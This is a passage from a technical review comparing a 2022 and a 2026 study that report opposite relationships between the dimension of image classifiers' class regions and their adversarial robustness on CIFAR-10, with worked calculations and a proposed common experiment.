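If the PR depends on the starting images, the same network should have a different PR when the searches start from something other than noise. In a blog post criticising the 2026 study, searches that started from images of a single uniform colour gave a PR of about 3 and a two-nearest-neighbour (2NN) estimate of about 13. The post gives few details of the test and is labelled an early version, so on its own it is weak evidence that the PR depends on the starting images.

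However, this result is expected from the arithmetic. An image of one uniform colour has only three free values, for red, green and blue. If these vary independently and equally, the starting images have a PR of exactly 3, and short searches barely change this value.

The table extends the calculation to three kinds of starting image. It assumes that the displacements vary equally in 100 directions, and that these don't overlap with the directions in which photographs or uniform colours vary. The photographs have a PR of 10 and a total variance of 190.

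| Starting images | PR before the search | PR after short searches (V = 1) | PR after long searches (V = 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3,072 | 3,071 | 255 |
| Photographs | 10 | 10 | 67 |
| Uniform colours | 3 | 3 | 18 |

The short searches represent a fragile network and the long ones a robust network. The fragile network has the higher PR when both searches start from noise, but the robust network has the higher PR when both start from photographs or uniform colours. With noise, the robust network's PR is 255, close to the average of about 250 that Salvatore and colleagues report for the most robust networks. Changing the starting images could therefore reverse the sign of the relationship between PR and robustness, even if the networks stayed the same.

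Real searches may behave differently because their displacements depend on the starting image. A search that goes far enough might end among the same images wherever it began, and the PR of a robust network would then depend much less on the starting images than the table suggests.

Salvatore and colleagues also ran searches from photographs and found distances similar to those from noise. This answers the objection for the distances, but they do not give a PR for the images that these searches produced. Calculating it would be a quick and informative test.

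Noise is still a better starting point than uniform colours for describing a region as a whole, because noise-like images fill nearly all the volume of the cube of valid images. In an artificial class that contains every image whose average value is below 0.4 or above 0.6, points drawn evenly have a PR of about 75. Searches from noise would give about 85, and searches from uniform colours about 3. So the blog test is not evidence that the true PR of a class region is 3, and its author doesn't believe that it is.

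### Which images people would recognise

The photographs in a class have a PR of about 10, but they are only some of the images that people would assign to that class. In the blog post, adding noise to recognisable images raised both the PR and the 2NN estimate to about 250, which equals the average PR of the most robust networks in the survey.

A calculation makes this figure plausible. In a set of pictures where a cat fills a quarter of the area and uniform noise fills the rest, the PR is about 325 if the cat part has a PR of 10 and an average variance of 0.05 per value. If the cat fills only an eighth, the PR is about 1,065. People would recognise the cat in both sets if the resolution were high enough. The 2NN estimate should be sensitive to much weaker noise, because it depends on the distances between neighbouring samples.

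The PR of the human equivalent of a class region therefore depends on which recognisable images the researcher includes. This casts doubt on the size of the gap that Salvatore and colleagues report, and therefore on the estimate of exponentially many extra images. The gap exists whichever human images are chosen, because standard networks are at least 90% confident about images in which people see only noise.

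A fairer comparison would show people and networks the same images. Researchers could add increasing amounts of noise to photographs and compare the noise level at which people no longer recognise the object with the level at which each network's confidence falls. They could also show people the noise-like images that networks classify confidently.

The two main studies report different PRs even for ordinary photographs, with 260 for a CIFAR-10 class in the 2022 study and about 10 in the 2026 study. If 260 were the right benchmark, the class regions of the most robust networks would already have a PR as low as that of photographs, and Salvatore and colleagues could not claim that a misalignment in dimension remained.

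Fort and colleagues' figure of 260 is too high to be consistent with their other result for these photographs, that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance. Even with 20 more directions, their margin of error, the PR could be at most about 146. They cite a 2017 paper for their definition of the PR, and Amin cites the same paper for the standard formula, which uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The discrepancy therefore probably comes from their calculation rather than their definition.

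They may have put the square roots of the eigenvalues into the formula instead of the eigenvalues. This is an easy mistake because singular value decomposition, a common way to analyse such data, produces numbers proportional to these square roots.

To see whether this could explain the figure, suppose the eigenvalues fall with rank j in proportion to $j^{-1.4}$. About 97 directions then account for 90% of the variance, and the PR is about 7. Using the square roots of the eigenvalues in the formula instead raises the PR to about 390. It would be lower if the smallest eigenvalues fell faster than this, as the very small variances that Salvatore and colleagues found in photographs suggest they do. The hypothesis therefore gives a figure of about the right size, but neither paper confirms it. Whatever the cause, a PR of about 10 is far easier to reconcile with the 98 directions than a PR of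 260.

### Dimension and volume

The argument that high-dimensional class regions fill much of the input space is really about volume, which neither main study measured.

Dimension and volume can vary separately even in simple sets of images. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, study images of simple shapes that differ in four controlled properties: size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The images of each shape form a four-dimensional set, whose volume depends on how much the images change as the properties vary. Doubling the range of horizontal positions roughly doubles the volume, but the dimension is still four.

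The PR can fall even when a region grows. Images with an average value above 0.6 have a PR of about 3,071, although they fill less than $10^{-80}$ of the cube. Images with an average above 0.5 have almost the same PR and fill half the cube. Adding the images with an average below 0.4 to those above 0.6 doubles the volume but lowers the PR from about 3,071 to about 75. The large difference between bright and dark images creates one direction with far more variance than any other, and the PR is low whenever a few directions dominate.

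The low PR of a robust network's class region could therefore mean either that the region has a small volume or that it contains several groups of images far apart from one another.

The volume is hard to measure directly, because random sampling would almost never find a region that fills a tiny share of the cube. Estimating it in stages might work. The first stage would measure the share of noise images to which the network gives a probability above, say, 15% for the class. The next would measure the share of those images with a probability above 20%, and so on up to 90%. Multiplying these shares would give an estimate of the region's share of the cube. Each stage after the first would need a way to generate new images above the previous threshold. If the volume were much smaller in robust networks, this would support the geometric argument without relying on the PR.

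Koulakis and Seibold compute volumes from dense, regular grids of images, which works for sets with one to four dimensions but not for class regions. They built sets with known geometry because general-purpose estimators are unreliable or hard to use on real data. Researchers could take the same approach and test the sampling procedure of Salvatore and colleagues on artificial classifiers whose regions have a known PR and volume, such as the one based on average brightness.

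### The effect of confidence

A class region also depends on the scale of a network's raw scores, although that scale has no effect on robustness. Multiplying all the raw scores by the same positive number doesn't change which class the network predicts, so the same perturbations still fool it.

The multiplier does change the probabilities. If it is very large, the network gives nearly every input a probability close to 100% for one class, and a class's 90% region includes nearly all the inputs that the network assigns to that class. If it is close to zero, all ten classes have a probability of about 10% and the 90% region is empty. Changing the multiplier can therefore enlarge or shrink a class region enormously without changing the network's robustness.

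Robust networks are less confident about photographs than standard ones, so a 90% threshold is harder for them to reach. Raising a robust network's typical confidence from about 65% to 90% would require multiplying its raw scores by about 1.6 if the remaining probability is split equally among the other nine classes, or by about 3.5 if it all belongs to one class.

The effect on the PR could be large. Suppose the starting noise favours no class and the target class's lead over the other classes grows at a constant rate during the search. Doubling the scores then halves the distance to the threshold, and so quarters the variance of the displacements. In the table's example, V falls from 400 to 100 and the PR rises from 255 to 918. Multiplying the scores by 1.6 would raise the PR to about 580, and by 3.5 to about 2,200.

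The effect is smaller if the network initially favours another class, because the search must first move far enough to overcome that lead, and that distance doesn't depend on the scale. Differences in confidence could therefore explain much of the gap in PR between robust and standard networks, but probably not all of it. They would make the negative correlation between PR and robustness look stronger than it is.

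Researchers could avoid the problem by using a threshold that adjusts to each network. For example, they could measure the predicted class's lead in raw score over the next-highest class on correctly classified photographs, and define the class region as all inputs for which the lead is at least the median of these values. Multiplying the scores would scale the leads and the threshold equally, so the region would not change.

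The scale of the scores may matter less for the cutting-plane dimension d*, because the searches inside slices have no limit on pixel values. If a network's output is close to linear, a search can make up for smaller scores by going farther, and whether it succeeds depends mainly on the directions available in the slice. If confidence levels off or reverses far from the photographs, the scale can still affect d*.

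### Why the results have opposite signs

The table compares how the two studies reached their opposite results on CIFAR-10.

| | 2022 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Trained without a defence against attacks | 17 from research on defences, one standard |
| Kind of robustness | Noise and other corruptions | Adversarial attacks within 8/255 |
| Starting images | Photographs of other classes | Noise |
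| Directions open to a search | A random slice | All 3,072 |
| Limits on pixel values | None mentioned | 0 to 1 |
| Usual threshold | 50% | 90% |
| Meaning of a high dimension | Low-dimensional slices can reach the region | The final images vary about equally in most directions |

The difference in networks alone may explain the opposite signs. The 165 networks in the 2022 robustness experiment had no adversarial training, so they probably all had a robust accuracy close to 0%. In the 2026 study's plot of dimension against robust accuracy, they would all be at the left edge, with the single standard network. Both trends could be correct if dimension increases as ordinary training improves and decreases when developers add adversarial training.

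Both studies examined WideResNets, and both found that standard networks have class regions of nearly full dimension. But the PR of the standard network is almost the same as that of pure noise, so it cannot reveal the small differences that Fort and colleagues found between standard networks. If Salvatore and colleagues had measured all 165 networks, they might have obtained a PR of about 3,060 for every one.

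The kind of robustness tested also matters. Ford and colleagues found a close link between robustness to noise and robustness to attack. However, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is too weak to show whether a network can withstand attacks at 8/255, because it would almost never push an image across a boundary that such an attack can just reach. Even with the same networks and the same measure of dimension, dimension could correlate positively with one kind of robustness and negatively with the other.

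The two measures can also rank the same regions in opposite orders. Compare a ball whose centre is ten radii away from the starting photograph with the artificial class of bright and dark images:

| Region | PR | Effective dimension from slices |
|---|---|---|
| Distant ball | 3,072 | About 31 |
| Bright and dark images | About 75 | At least 3,071 |

The ball has the maximum PR because it is equally wide in all directions, but low-dimensional slices usually miss it. The bright and dark images have a low PR, but if pixel values have no limits, almost every line through a photograph outside the class reaches an image bright or dark enough to belong to it. As robustness increases across a set of networks, PR could therefore fall while the effective dimension measured from slices rises.

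The slicing method's result for adversarially trained networks is hard to predict. Their scores change more slowly, but this matters little if the search can go as far as necessary. If the scores also change more steadily over long distances, low-dimensional slices might reach the class regions easily. This would make d* low, and the two measures would give conflicting results for the same networks. If the networks instead give low-confidence predictions for most unusual inputs, d* would be high, which would mean that the results differ mainly because the studies examined different networks.

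The starting images probably do not explain the 2022 result, because Fort and colleagues found that changing the source of the images had no effect on d*. They could explain part of the 2026 result, because the PR can depend strongly on them. No experiment has isolated the effect of limiting pixel values.

The evidence suggests that the studies disagree because they compared different kinds of networks and used the word "dimension" for different quantities. The difference in networks is clear from the two papers' descriptions of their experiments, and the difference in quantities follows from the definitions. The starting noise and the confidence threshold may also exaggerate the trend reported in 2026, but it is not known how much they affect results on real networks. There is no good evidence of a direct contradiction, which would require the same measure to give conflicting results for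 the same networks and the same kind of robustness.

### Ensembles and a common test

Ensembles complicate this comparison because they break the general pattern in the 2022 study. Adding networks improves accuracy but lowers the dimension of the class regions. Fort and colleagues suggest that ensembles may improve performance in a geometrically different way from other methods. An ensemble is less confident on strange inputs that only one of its members classifies with high confidence, and adversarial training also makes it harder to reach high confidence from noise. In both cases the dimension may fall because fewer inputs that look nothing like photographs receive a high probability.

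Ensembles may still be vulnerable to attack despite this similarity. If every member is vulnerable and the attacker knows all of them, the attacker can compute a perturbation against their average output. Small ensembles probably also reduce the dimension only modestly, so they might gain little protection even if the hypothesis of Salvatore and colleagues is correct. A lack of robustness in such an ensemble would be only weak evidence against their hypothesis.

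Neither study applied both measures to the same networks, and no published comparison seems to have done so since. Salvatore and colleagues (2026) do not cite the 2022 paper, although the two papers share two authors, and do not discuss why the earlier result has the opposite sign.

A suitable test could use a single architecture, such as WideResNet-28-10, in five versions:

- a standard network
- a network trained on fewer images
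- a network trained on noisy images
- an adversarially trained network
- an ensemble of standard networks.

Researchers would measure d*, the PR, and accuracy under noise and under attack for each version. They would measure d* and the PR with and without limits on pixel values, use a threshold that adjusts to each network's confidence, and start the PR searches from both noise and photographs.

The PR measurements do not need a million samples per class. With 10,000, a true PR of 3,072 would be measured as about 2,350 and a true PR of 250 as about 244, so the difference would still be obvious. The bias-corrected estimator of Chun and colleagues could remove much of the remaining error. The computation needed to measure d* may be a greater obstacle. It led Fort and colleagues to restrict their own robustness experiment to two classes.

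If the PR fell with robust accuracy when searches started from noise but rose when they started from photographs, the sign of the 2026 result would depend on the starting images. If the adversarially trained network had a low dimension by both measures, whatever the starting images, the difference between the two studies' networks would better explain why their results disagree.
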